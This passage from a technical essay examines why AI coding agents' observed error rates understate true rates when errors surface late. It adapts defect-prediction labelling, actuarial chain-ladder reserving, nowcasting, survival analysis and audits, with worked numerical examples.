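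Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of an AI-written change than within seven days of other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these authors seem simply to have been busier. Counting bug fixes is also an imprecise test for quick repairs, because the same author opened one within a week in about 45% of all cases, and the data don't show which fix repaired which change.

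Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, growing faster than other pull requests. AI may have helped the company clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have contained more bugs. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

Reverts mostly reveal errors that surface early. Developers can easily undo a change from yesterday, but after six months other code depends on it, so a developer who finds a bug will usually repair the faulty part and leave the rest. Developers also revert code for reasons other than mistakes, for example when a company postpones a feature.

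Revert rates also depend on how a study detects reverts. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a later commit to the file it had changed most had a message that looked like a revert. That commit may have undone somebody else's work, so pull requests that touch frequently changed files will have higher revert rates even if nothing is wrong with them.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also used agents, while most of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. The low rate for Codex may partly reflect which projects people use it on. Devin had the highest revert rate in Kraishan's study, but Liu and colleagues found fewer code problems per commit for Devin than for any of the other four tools they compared, which did not include Codex.

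Kraishan also measured follow-up commits per changed line, and Claude Code did best, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines compared with 5.3 for people. But its typical pull request was more than nine times as large, and the difference in the raw number of follow-up commits was negligible.

### Problems that a checker can already see

Liu and colleagues avoid the uncertainty about changed lines by tracking specific problems. Their automatic checkers found 484,366 new issues in about 302,600 AI commits, and 22.7% of the issues that could be tracked were still present in the latest version of the project. One is a network request that Devin wrote in a search tool in December 2024 without setting a time limit. If the server never responds, the program may wait forever.

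If developers removed such issues at a steady pace, fewer of the old ones would be left. The data show no such pattern.

| Age of the issue | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

One explanation is that most issues disappear quickly or not at all. The age groups also come from different mixes of projects and tools, which could hide a decline. The quick disappearances may be partly an artifact, because the search also covered side branches, and an issue that never reached the main branch could count as removed. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the pipeline had correctly labeled about 85% of the issues as present or gone.

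These figures don't measure latency in the sense used here, because a checker could have reported every one of these issues on the day the agent introduced it. The time until removal mainly shows how much anyone cared about fixing them. Nearly nine in ten concerned style and maintainability, such as unused variables. The study also has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether issues in human-written code last longer or shorter.

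### What nobody has measured yet

Calculating φ for an AI agent requires the full distribution of latencies for its errors, which none of the studies reviewed here provides. They report how many lines had changed or how many reverts had occurred by some date, usually an early one. The last column of this table shows what share of bugs would have a fix by that date if agents' bugs surfaced as slowly as those in the 2025 kernel data.

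| Study | What it counts | Follow-up after the merge | Share of kernel-like bugs fixed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Bug fixes by the same author | 7 and 14 days | 6% and 9% |
| Kraishan | Reverts | 90 days | 26% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Changed lines | At least 5 months | 33% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines touched by bug fixes | 180 days, for the totals given above | 36% |

Agents' errors might surface sooner than kernel bugs, because many crash the program the first time the line runs. Of the 28,931 issues that Liu and colleagues classed as affecting correctness, 23,856 were undefined names like the one in firecrawl. But automatic checkers are good at finding this kind of mistake and poor at finding subtle ones, so the count is weak evidence of how common each kind is. Agents' errors might also surface later than kernel bugs, if fewer people have read the code closely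 enough to notice them.

A better study would start from confirmed bugs in agents' work and record when the agent introduced each one and when somebody found it, as the "Fixes:" lines in the Linux kernel roughly do for human code. It would also have to keep tracking changes in which nobody had found a bug. Even then, the data would cover only a short period. Xia and Miller began in May 2025 because that was when agents' contributions became substantial, so most AI-written code in open-source projects is less than two years old. By comparison, about a fifth of the kernel bugs that developers fixed in 2025 had been there for more than five years.

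## How long to wait before calling an action clean

Waiting is the simplest way to deal with errors that surface late. A team picks a waiting time, such as 90 days, and counts an action as clean only if nobody has traced an error to it by then.

Most of the research on this rule comes from just-in-time defect prediction, in which a machine-learning model estimates, when a developer commits a code change, how likely the change is to contain a defect. To train such a model or check its accuracy, researchers have to label past changes as defective or clean. They call the delay before a change gets its label "verification latency".

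Song and Minku describe the labeling procedure in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*. Suppose the waiting time is 90 days and a developer commits a change on 1 January. If someone traces a defect to the change on 10 February, the change gets the label "defective" that day. If nobody has found a defect in it by 1 April, it gets the label "clean". If a defect turns up in June, the researchers correct the label, but by then the prediction model has learned from the wrong one.

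Too short a wait can make a defective change look clean, but it can't make a clean change look defective. Song, Li and colleagues (2022) add in *A novel data stream learning approach to tackle one-sided label noise* that no single waiting time is right for every change, because some defects take much longer to surface than others.

In a track record, this procedure can overstate recent errors, because they get their label before clean actions of the same age do. A team therefore has to leave out every action younger than the waiting time, even if someone has already found an error in it. If the team then judges each action by what people knew when it was exactly W days old, the observed error rate is

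p × F(W)

where F(W) is the share of errors that surface within the waiting time. F(W) doesn't depend on how long the agent has been working or how fast its workload is growing, so a new agent no longer looks better just because its work is recent. But the observed rate is still too low. With exponential latencies averaging 90 days, a 30-day wait catches 28% of the errors and a 90-day wait catches 63%.

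### How many labels are wrong

In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues measured the time from faulty commit to fix in ten open-source projects. They used SZZ, an algorithm that takes a bug fix and finds the commits that last changed the repaired lines. The delays ranged from 1 day to 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years. The table shows five of the projects.

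| Project | A quarter of defects fixed within | Half within | Three quarters within | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 days | 15 days | 140 days | 2,078 days |
| Camel | 2 days | 29 days | 266 days | 3,346 days |
| Nova | 20 days | 97 days | 268 days | 2,355 days |
| Tomcat | 11 days | 201 days | 871 days | 4,210 days |
| Spring Integration | 75 days | 417 days | 1,030 days | 3,542 days |

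In eight of the ten projects, the median delay was below 90 days or not far above it, so after 90 days about half or more of the defective changes in most projects have the right label. Cabral and colleagues recommend waiting that long and argue that a longer wait would make the examples too old to be useful.

A 90-day wait may be good enough for training a model, but it isn't for estimating an error rate. By then, a team would have missed about half of the known defects in Nova and nearly three quarters of those in Spring Integration. In all ten projects, a quarter of the known defects took about 140 days or more to surface. The real delays are probably longer because of right truncation.

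Song and Minku tested waits of 15, 30, 60 and 90 days on 13 projects. They checked the "clean" labels using only changes old enough for 99% of the known defects to have surfaced. With a 15-day wait, about half of the defective changes got a "clean" label, according to a follow-up by Song, Minku and Yao (2023), *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures*. Extending the wait to 90 days lowered that share by about 26 percentage points in the median project, which would leave roughly a quarter. The reduction ranged from about 10 to 71 points across projects.

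These shares are lower than the delays in the table suggest, probably because Song and Minku used only the first 5,000 changes of each project, and errors in later changes took longer to surface. The share of wrong labels was 13 percentage points higher over the first 5,000 changes than over the first 1,000. Developers may check a young project more closely, or bugs may take longer to fix as the code grows. In either case, a waiting time that a team chooses early in a project may later be too short.

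A team can reduce wrong labels by updating them. In the follow-up, Song, Minku and Yao labeled all the changes on one later date, using everything known by then. Most changes were much older than the minimum wait, so with a 15-day minimum, about 30% of the defective changes were labeled "clean", down from 50%. Updating labels gives a better estimate of a single agent's error rate, but to compare two agents, a team still has to judge their actions after the same amount of time.

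### Why researchers may prefer a short wait

Song and Minku recommend waiting 15 days by default, despite the wrong labels. They wanted to track how well a prediction model was currently working. They scored the model by its G-mean, the square root of the product of the share of defective changes it flags and the share of clean changes it lets through. The wrong labels from a shorter wait typically shifted the estimated score by less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 100, and by about 3 points at most.

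But a longer wait also means judging the model on older changes, and projects change over time. In the median project, the estimated score was about 4 points less accurate with a 90-day wait than with a 15-day wait. In VS Code, the choice of waiting time made a difference of up to 25 points.

Longer waits worked better in four of the 13 projects. In Nova, one of the four, the kinds of changes developers made stayed fairly stable, and 90 days gave the best estimate. The best estimate for Broadleaf, where the kinds of changes varied a lot, came from waiting 15 days. Song and Minku found no strong correlation between a project's best waiting time and the time its defects took to surface. They suggest a shorter wait when a team knows a major refactoring or a large new feature is coming.

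The advice to wait only 15 days doesn't apply to measuring error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are defective, and a model flags 70 of them along with 180 of the 900 clean ones. Its G-mean is the square root of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.75. Now suppose half of the defective changes are mislabeled clean, and the model flags 70% of each half. It then lets through 77% of the changes labeled clean instead of 80%, so its G-mean falls only to 0.74, but the observed error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

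### Recent releases look cleanest

Some researchers measure the delay in releases instead of days. They call a defect dormant if people find it only several releases after it was introduced, whether or not it has already caused trouble. Song, Minku and Yao cite a 2014 study by Chen and colleagues of 20 Apache Software Foundation projects, in which typically 33% of the defects introduced in one version were found only in later versions.

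Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, examined more than 4,000 defects in 19 Apache projects. They labeled the classes (units of Java code) in each project's early releases twice, once using what people knew at the time and once using what they knew at the end of the project. In the median project, 54% of the classes that turned out to be defective were labeled defective the first time. In BookKeeper, 167 of 836 were, or 20%. The paper calls these percentages losses, but its counts show they are the shares of defective classes already found at the first labeling.

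The undiscovered defects are most common in the latest releases, so those releases look cleaner than they are. A prediction model trained on such data learns to treat many defective classes as clean. When Falessi and colleagues trained models on this data, recall, the share of defective classes a model catches, was typically about 90% lower than with the later labels. Precision, the share of a model's warnings that are correct, didn't change significantly.

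Their remedy is to drop the last release's clean-labeled classes from the training data and keep its defective ones. The gain in recall is about 30% in the paper's summary but 41% in its detailed results. Both figures are relative, so a recall of 10% would rise to 13% or 14%. The table shows what happened when they did the same for more releases.

| Releases with "clean" labels removed | Change in recall | Change in precision |
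|---|---|---|
| 1 | +41% | +17% |
| 2 | +67% | −1% |
| 3 | +45% | −27% |
| 4 | +29% | −39% |

Removing clean examples also makes a model more likely to raise an alarm, which would increase recall even if the labels were no better. More alarms would normally lower precision, but precision rose when Falessi and colleagues removed the clean labels of one release, so they attribute the improvement to better labels. Beyond two releases, the loss of data and the age of what remains outweigh the benefit.

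McIntosh and Kamei had earlier found that models do best when trained on the last three months of changes, which seems to contradict this. Falessi and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, and compare training data to vegetables, which should be neither unripe nor rotten.

A team that wants to know an agent's error rate should adapt the remedy by leaving out recent errors as well as recent clean actions.

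### Whether rankings survive

A team choosing between two agents may only need to know which is better, not their exact error rates. Song and Minku ranked prediction models using early labels and again using the true labels, and the order was identical in 28 of 39 cases. They conclude that rankings are probably reliable whatever the waiting time.

This was an easy test, though. The models were variants of a single method and differed only in the waiting time used to train them. The order was right in all 13 cases with only two variants to rank, and exactly right in 15 of the 26 cases with three or four.

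*On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020) compared 15 prediction methods on 18 Apache projects, using six measures of accuracy. The early labels identified the best method in 49 of 108 cases, and the early ranking correlated strongly with the true one in only 19. In three projects every correlation is exactly zero, which may be due to ties or missing values, but excluding those projects still leaves only 19 of 90. The same researchers' 2021 paper doesn't repeat this analysis.

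Ranking agents by observed error rate gives the right order if their errors surface equally fast. Otherwise, the order can be wrong for a long time. Suppose agent A has a true error rate of 3%, and its errors are mostly crashes that surface after 45 days on average. Agent B has a true error rate of 4%, but its errors are subtler and take 180 days on average. A can look worse than B at first because a larger share of its errors has surfaced.

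| Waiting time | Observed rate, agent A | Observed rate, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 90 days | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 year | 3.0% | 3.5% |

Agent B looks better until the waiting time reaches about eight months. An early ranking is therefore more reliable when the agents do similar work in the same codebase and make similar kinds of mistakes.

### What a long wait costs

If latency is exponential with a mean of τ days, an error has a chance c of surfacing within −τ ln(1 − c) days. With a mean of 90 days, for example, an error has a 90% chance of surfacing within about 207 days. The next table gives the wait for different kinds of error, using the latencies assumed earlier.

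| Kind of error | Wait for a 50% chance | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in continuously fuzzed code | 5 days | 17 days | 22 days |
| Illustration with a mean of 90 days | 62 days | 207 days | 270 days |
| Ordinary bugs in a large codebase | 1.0 year | 7.4 years | 11.5 years |
| Security vulnerabilities | 2.8 years | 9.2 years | 12 years |

Waiting is practical for crashes in fuzzed code, but no team will wait seven years for ordinary bugs to surface in something like the Linux kernel before deciding whether to trust an agent.

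Even a 207-day wait leaves much of the record unused. If an agent has worked steadily for a year, only the first 158 days of its work are old enough to count. If its workload instead doubles every 90 days, about 20% of its actions are old enough. If it doubles every 30 days, fewer than 1% are.

A 207-day wait leaves only evidence that is about seven months old or older, and the agent may have changed since. But with a mean latency of 90 days, a 30-day wait makes the observed error rate about 3.5 times too low. If the team doesn't correct for the missing errors, the 207-day wait still gives an estimate closer to the current true rate in relative terms, unless that rate has more than tripled or fallen below about a quarter of its old value.

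Changes of that size do happen. Cabral and colleagues found that the share of changes labeled defective in the Camel project fell from about 40% to less than 10% over almost eleven years. They say the software may have matured, or people may have found defects faster in the project's early days.

A team can trust some "clean" labels more than others instead of using one waiting time for everything. Song, Li and colleagues estimated how reliable each label was from the labels of similar past changes, and trained their model more heavily on the reliable ones. In 13 of 14 projects, this worked better than trusting all labels equally. In Tomcat, the model caught 55% of the defective changes instead of 32%, although it let through fewer clean ones (71% instead of 85%).

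A team could set a different wait for each kind of action. Two or three weeks might be enough for crashes in fuzzed code. For a backup setting, the team should wait for a successful restore, however long that takes.

### What an old version's record says about a new one

Suppose a team switches to a new version of its agent every 90 days and uses a 207-day wait. The wait for version 1's first action ends when version 3 is in use, and the wait for its last action ends when version 4 is. The team will never have a settled record for the version it is using, so it has to decide how well the records of older versions predict the current one's errors.

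None of the defect-prediction studies tested whether an AI model's track record applies to a new version, but the formula p × F(W) helps to separate the parts that are likely to carry over. F(W), which describes how fast errors surface, depends partly on how people use, test and monitor the code. A new version of the agent doesn't change that, so the old record can give a rough idea of F(W). The true error rate p depends more on the agent itself, and carries over best when the errors have an outside cause, such as an outdated manual that both versions read.

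Comparing two versions' actions after the same short wait gives some information about the new version's error rate. Suppose people found errors in 0.6% of the old version's actions within 30 days, and eventually in 2%. The new version's 30-day figure is 0.3%. If its errors surface as fast as the old version's did, its true error rate is about 1%.

But the new version may make a different mix of errors. Suppose the old version made obvious errors in 1% of its actions and subtle errors in another 1%. If half of the obvious errors and a tenth of the subtle ones surfaced within 30 days, that gives the 0.6%. If the new version makes obvious errors in only 0.4% of its actions and subtle ones as often as before, its 30-day figure is 0.3%. The team would think the error rate had halved, when it had fallen by only 30%, from 2% to 1.4%. To guard against this, the team can check whether the new version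 still makes the kinds of errors that surfaced late in the old one.

The record also has to show which version took each action. Suppose both versions take ten actions a day with a true error rate of 2% and a mean latency of 90 days. In the first 30 days after the switch, people will find about four errors, and the old version will have made about three of them. A team that counted errors by discovery date would blame the new version for all four.

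To account for gradual shifts, Song and Minku give old evidence less and less weight. Each newly labeled change reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, so a change counts half as much once 69 more have arrived. A switch to a new version is more abrupt, so a team may want to reduce the weight of the old record all at once. If it counts 1,000 old actions without an error as 100, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate instead of 0.3%, even if all the errors would have surfaced by now. How much to reduce the weight depends on the team's judgment of how similar the two versions are, and can't be determined from the old record alone.

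## Estimating the errors not yet seen

If a team can estimate the observed fraction φ, it can divide the number of known errors by φ to get the likely total before every error has surfaced. φ is hard to know, but insurers, epidemiologists and advertisers face the same problem and estimate such fractions from older cases.

### The chain ladder

Insurers owe money for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet, and they call these claims "incurred but not reported". In the 1960s, New York law already required insurers to hold reserves for losses "whether reported or unreported" (Friedland, 2010, *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*). The unreported share depends heavily on the type of insurance. At the end of 2007, US insurers estimated that unreported amounts made up 2% of that year's costs for car damage but 93% for medical malpractice.

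The chain ladder is one of the most common ways to estimate these amounts, and it works equally well on counts of errors. In this example, which uses invented figures, an agent takes 1,000 actions a month from January to April. The table shows how many errors people had found in each month's work as it aged.

| Month of the actions | Errors found by the end of month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
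|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| February | 5 | 9 | 12 | |
| March | 4 | 9 | | |
| April | 5 | | | |

The method first measures how fast the known errors grow. Three cohorts are at least two months old, and their known errors grew from 13 to 26 between the first and second month, a growth factor of 2.0. Two cohorts have reached a third month, and their known errors grew from 17 to 22, a factor of 1.294. Only January has reached a fourth month, and its count grew from 10 to 11, a factor of 1.1. The method then multiplies each younger cohort's count by the growth factors for the months it has not yet reached.

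| Month of the actions | Errors found | Growth still to come | Estimated total | Observed rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 | none | 11.0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| February | 12 | 1.1 | 13.2 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| March | 9 | 1.294 × 1.1 | 12.8 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| April | 5 | 2.0 × 1.294 × 1.1 | 14.2 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| All | 37 | | 51.2 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

April looks like the agent's best month by far until the correction, which makes it look much like the others. The correction raises the count from 37 known errors to an estimated total of about 51, so the observed fraction φ is about 0.72.

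The estimate leaves out every error that surfaces after the fourth month, because no cohort is older than that. Actuaries allow for such late claims with a "tail factor", which they have to choose without data from the table. It can matter more than all the other factors. If the agent's errors surfaced as slowly as the Linux bugs that developers fixed in 2025, the three growth factors would be about 1.95, 1.32 and 1.19. With so few errors, nobody could distinguish those from 2.0, 1.294 and 1.1. But only 28% of the errors would have surfaced by the end of a cohort's fourth month, and 37 known errors would imply a total of about 190.

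Small counts also make the estimate fragile. The factor of 1.1 depends on a single error in January's work. The estimated total would be 47 if nobody had found that error, and 56 if people had found one more. The estimate for April multiplies five errors by 2.85. Even if the factors were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for April's true error rate would be roughly 0.5% to 3.3% because of chance alone.

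Multiplying known errors by a factor always gives zero for a cohort with no known errors. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson technique, which Friedland's textbook also covers, avoids this by estimating hidden errors from an expected rate. The first three cohorts average about 12.3 errors each, and about 65% of a cohort's errors are still hidden after its first month. A cohort with no known errors after its first month would therefore get an estimate of 8 errors, and April, with five known errors, would get 13.

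### Correcting recent case counts

Epidemiologists use the same calculation, which they call nowcasting, when reports of illness arrive late. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) discusses late insurance claims and late disease reports as versions of one problem. An outbreak can seem to be fading in uncorrected data because the latest cases haven't been reported yet.

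Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, tested a chain-ladder method on COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany. They made an estimate every day for about five months and compared each one with the count 40 days later. The estimates were consistently closer to the final counts than the raw counts were, and the 95% prediction intervals contained 96% of the final counts.

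This is good evidence that the method works when delays are short and older cohorts are plentiful. The average delay was only a few days, and each estimate drew on 120 days of data. The comparison also left out reports that took more than 40 days, so it didn't test the method on delays longer than that.

The researchers also varied the amount of past data. With the German figures, doubling it improved the estimates by about 6% and halving it made them about 8% worse. But older data can be out of date. When the researchers estimated norovirus cases in England separately for each day of the week, they needed a longer history to have enough data, and the results got worse. They suspect that reporting delays had changed over that time.

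### Following each action with Kaplan–Meier

The kernel studies described earlier used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to follow bugs. A team can also use it to follow actions, in three steps:

1. For each action, note its age when somebody found an error in it. If nobody has, note its present age.
2. For each month of age, divide the errors found at that age by the number of actions that entered the month under observation and without a known error.
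3. Subtract each of these shares from one and multiply the results.

In the invented example, people found errors in 18 of 4,000 actions in their first month, 13 of 2,987 in their second, 5 of 1,983 in their third and 1 of 990 in their fourth. Multiplying the chances of getting through each month without a known error gives a 98.77% chance of getting through all four. So an estimated 1.23% of actions have a known error by the end of their fourth month, close to the chain ladder's estimate of 1.28%.

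Clean actions and actions whose errors have yet to surface both enter the calculation as "no known error so far", so the estimator can't distinguish them. In the kernel studies every case was a bug, so the result described how long bugs last. Here most cases are clean actions, and the 1.23% estimates p × F at four months, which is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that have surfaced by then. A true error rate of 1.23% would give that result if every error surfaces within four months, as would a rate of 4.4% if only 28% do.

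It also assumes that how long a team watches an action is unrelated to whether the action contains an error, and it gives no information about delays longer than the age of the oldest action. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, studied software that raises an alarm when a stream of data changes. They proved that a Kaplan–Meier estimate of the average delay approaches the true value as the data grow, but only if no delay is longer than the longest observation.

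The chain ladder needs less information. It uses the number of clean actions only at the end, to turn errors into a rate, so a dated list of known errors is enough to estimate how many there are. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) describes a result by Hiabu that explains why this works. Each growth factor corresponds to a hazard measured backwards in time. Of the 11 errors known in January's work after four months, one surfaced in the fourth month, so the backward hazard is 1/11 and the growth factor is 1/(1 − 1/11) = 1.1. According to *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data* (2019), reversing time deals with right truncation.

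### Purchases that follow a click

Online advertisers want to know what share of clicks lead to a conversion, meaning a purchase or some other response. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) cites figures from the advertising company Criteo, where 35% of conversions came within an hour and about 13% came more than two weeks after the ad. A model trained on yesterday's clicks will count many people who will buy later as people who didn't buy.

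Chapelle, who had analyzed the Criteo data, combined two models in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), one for whether a click ever leads to a conversion and one for how long the conversion takes. If p is the chance that a click ever converts, and F(a) is the chance that a conversion happens within a days if it happens at all, then the chance of having seen no conversion after a days is 1 − p × F(a). This includes both people who will never buy and people who haven't bought yet, so there is no need to tell them apart.

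The same reasoning gives the chance that an action with no known error after a days contains one anyway:

p × (1 − F(a)) / (1 − p × F(a))

If 2% of an agent's actions contain errors, and the time until an error surfaces is exponentially distributed with a mean of 90 days, then an action with no known error after 30 days has a 1.4% chance of containing one. After 207 days the chance is 0.2%. A team could use these figures to decide which actions to review again, since the most recent are the most likely to contain an undiscovered error.

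Chapelle assumed exponential delays. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) argues that delays may not be exponential, and estimates their distribution from the data. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) points out that Chapelle's approach discards the delay model after training. A team judging an agent would want to keep that model, because it shows how much of the recent record is missing.

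Later models bring the method closer to Kaplan–Meier. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2022 design by Gao and Yang that divides the delay into time windows. The model predicts a separate hazard for each window. A click without a conversion counts toward a window only once the whole window has passed, so the model can learn about quick conversions from recent clicks and about slow ones from older clicks. It then multiplies the chances that a click gets through each window without a conversion.

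*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula p × F(W), with different names for the terms. Early results alone can't determine both p and F, so the paper's system learns the delays separately, from conversions as they arrive.

Those delays also need correcting, because they depend on how many clicks there were on each past day. Suppose an agent took 100 actions in March and 1,000 in April, and during April people found 2 errors in the March work and 10 in the April work. Per action, they found twice as many errors in the older work, even though the raw counts make it look as if most errors surface in the first month. Li and colleagues adjust for this using the number of conversions they expect from each group of past clicks. When the video company Kuaishou tested the system on live advertising, conversions rose by 2.1%.

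Advertisers have two advantages over a team with an AI agent. Kuaishou's system handles billions of requests a day, so it has plenty of data on delays. It also counts only conversions, such as purchases, that happen within a fixed window, whereas the team has to count software errors however late they surface.

### When people start finding errors faster

All these methods assume that errors in new work will surface as fast as errors in old work did. Friedland lists consistent claim processing and a stable mix of claims among the conditions for the chain ladder. For an agent, consistent processing means that people keep looking for errors as hard as before.

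Suppose that in April the team in the example gets better monitoring and finds errors twice as fast, so that in one month it finds all the errors it would otherwise have found in April and May. The known errors are now 11 in January's work, 13 in February's, 12 in March's and 10 in April's. The agent has made no more errors than before, so the best estimate of the total should still be about 51.

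| Detection in April | Known errors | Chain-ladder estimate | Estimated rate for April |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 37 | 51 | 1.4% |
| Twice as fast | 46 | 76 | 3.3% |
| Half as many errors found as usual | 30 | 35 | 0.6% |

With faster detection, only about five errors are still hidden, but the chain ladder predicts 30 more. It multiplies April's ten known errors by growth factors from earlier cohorts, as if detection had not sped up. Those factors have also risen, because they now include one month in which unusually many errors were found. After improving its monitoring, the team would wrongly conclude that its agent had become much worse.

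The case in the last row is more dangerous because the correction hides the problem it was meant to reveal. If people find only half as many errors in April, perhaps because a reviewer has left, the estimate falls to 35.

A team can sometimes recognize such a change by comparing cohorts at the same age. People found 4, 5 and 4 errors in the earlier cohorts during their first month, and with faster detection they found 10 in April's. That increase alone could mean the agent had got worse, but a worse agent would add errors only to April's work, and people also found unusually many in the work from February and March. Friedland advises actuaries to check managers' reports of changes against the data in this way, and to ask the claims department about anything that stands out.

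*Supervising the Chain Ladder* (Marais and Grove, 2026) lists the adjustments that actuaries then make by hand. One is to give recent growth more weight, which would make the estimate worse here, because using only the growth seen in April raises it from 76 to 92. Another is to shift the whole pattern earlier by treating each cohort as a month older than it is. That would work, but the team would have to know how much faster detection had become. Marais and Grove add that data can't confirm a change that hasn't happened yet. A team that plans to drop a review step next month can only guess how much longer errors will then stay hidden.

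Changes like these may explain why the chain ladder did poorly on real insurance data. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (Van Oirbeek, 2026) applied it to 452 portfolios of US insurers and compared the forecasts with what the insurers later paid. Later payments were 70% of the forecast in the median portfolio and below the forecast in 78% of portfolios. The 95% intervals from a standard method contained the actual amount only about half the time.

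Van Oirbeek suspects that the overshoot came from changes in the number and size of claims in the late 1990s. In a simulation where claims began to decline in the last few years of data, the chain ladder overshot in the same way. This shows that the intervals around a corrected error rate can be far too narrow when they allow only for chance. It doesn't prove what caused the original overshoot, and estimates could also be too low.

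### When the errors change, or the blame is wrong

The speed of discovery can also change because the agent starts making different errors. Suppose that in April it makes 14 errors of the usual kind and, because of a new type of task, 14 subtle ones that surface as slowly as kernel bugs. People would find about six of the 28 in the first month, and from those six the chain ladder would estimate a total of about 18. Charniga and colleagues recommend estimating delays separately for groups that may differ. A team could keep one table for crashes and another for subtle errors, but each table would contain fewer errors, so its growth factors would be less certain.

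Wrong attribution can distort the estimate in two ways. If people fail to trace a fifth of the agent's discovered errors back to it, and that share stays constant, the growth factors don't change. The estimate is then 51 when it should be 64, and the table doesn't show the difference. If people blame the right agent but the wrong action, the latencies are wrong instead. Suppose people blame two of the errors found in April, one in January's work and one in February's, on March changes that only moved the faulty code. The number of known errors stays at 37, but the estimated total falls to 48 because errors now seem to surface sooner.

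### A new agent with no old cohorts

A new kind of agent has no old work from which to calculate growth factors, so the team has to borrow latencies from another agent or from human code. If the new agent has taken 1,000 actions in its first month and people have found five errors, for example, the estimated total depends largely on which latencies the team borrows.

| Source of the latencies | Share of errors found in the first month | Estimated errors | Estimated rate |
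|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in continuously fuzzed code | 76% | 7 | 0.7% |
| The agent in the invented example | 35% | 14 | 1.4% |
| Exponential latencies with a mean of 90 days | 15% | 33 | 3.3% |
| Ordinary bugs in a large codebase | 9% | 55 | 5.5% |

Johnson and colleagues estimated hospital admissions for each German age group using reporting delays borrowed from the whole country instead of the group's own. The error score rose by 14% overall and more than doubled for children under five. Reports for young children arrived faster than average, so the method overestimated how many were still missing. The age group that gained most improved by only 1%. The researchers expect borrowing to be more useful when a group has very few cases or its own delays fluctuate rapidly.

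For an agent, underestimating the error rate is worse than overestimating it. If the agent's errors surface more slowly than those of the agent whose latencies the team borrows, the corrected rate will be too low, yet it will look more trustworthy than the raw one because it has been corrected. Borrowed latencies can also be too short because of right truncation, which leaves out errors that had not surfaced when the data was collected. *Statistical Learning of Trade Credit Insurance Network Data* (2025) warns that insurers who ignore right truncation may hold too little money.

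Simhaa and Kattumannil (2026) tried a similar transfer with batteries in *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection*. They trained a model on several kinds of battery cell and applied it to a chemistry absent from the training data. The model predicted that 7.4% of cells would reach the end of their life between one inspection and the next, but only 2.6% did. After they adjusted the model using the known outcomes of 30% of the new cells, its prediction for the others was 2.7%. The adjustment was less reliable for predictions over a longer period, and in one test it made them worse.

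A team with a month-old agent doesn't have known outcomes yet. As the first cohorts age, the team can replace the borrowed latencies with the agent's own, starting with the growth from the first month to the second. If it needs an answer sooner, it can have somebody closely examine a sample of the work for direct evidence of hidden errors.

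## What looking harder reveals

An agent's track record depends on how many errors it made and on how hard people have looked for them. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI models look for bugs in 20 open-source projects, using the code as it stood on 1 January 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reported 2,027 bugs for $8 at its lowest effort setting, and 6,636 in the same code for $131 at its highest.

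An active search finds some errors before ordinary use reveals them, as continuous fuzzing does for crashes. Suppose errors surface by themselves at a constant hazard of 1/τ, and a search finds them at an additional hazard of α. The mean latency then falls from τ to

1/(1/τ + α)

For example, suppose errors take 900 days on average to surface. Reviewers start re-examining each action at random times, every 180 days on average, and each review has a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one. Then α is 0.5/180 per day, and the mean latency falls to 257 days. After a year of steady work, φ is 0.47 instead of 0.18. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would have an observed rate of 0.9% instead of 0.4%, although its work is no worse.

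### Auditing a random sample

An audit can also estimate the true error rate without any data on latencies. Take the month-old agent with 1,000 actions and five known errors, for which borrowed latencies gave anything from 0.7% to 5.5%. The team picks n of the actions at random and has an auditor examine them closely, without saying which errors people already know about. If the auditor finds x errors, and normally catches a share s of the errors present, then

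p ≈ x/(n × s)

If the auditor catches 80% of errors and finds four in 200 actions, the estimated error rate is 4/(200 × 0.8), or 2.5%. The 1,000 actions would then contain about 25 errors. People knew of five, so φ was about 0.2.

Because the audit found only four errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 6.3%. That is no narrower than the range from borrowed latencies, but the team can narrow it by auditing more actions. If it audited 800 actions and found 16 errors, the interval would be about 1.4% to 4.0%.

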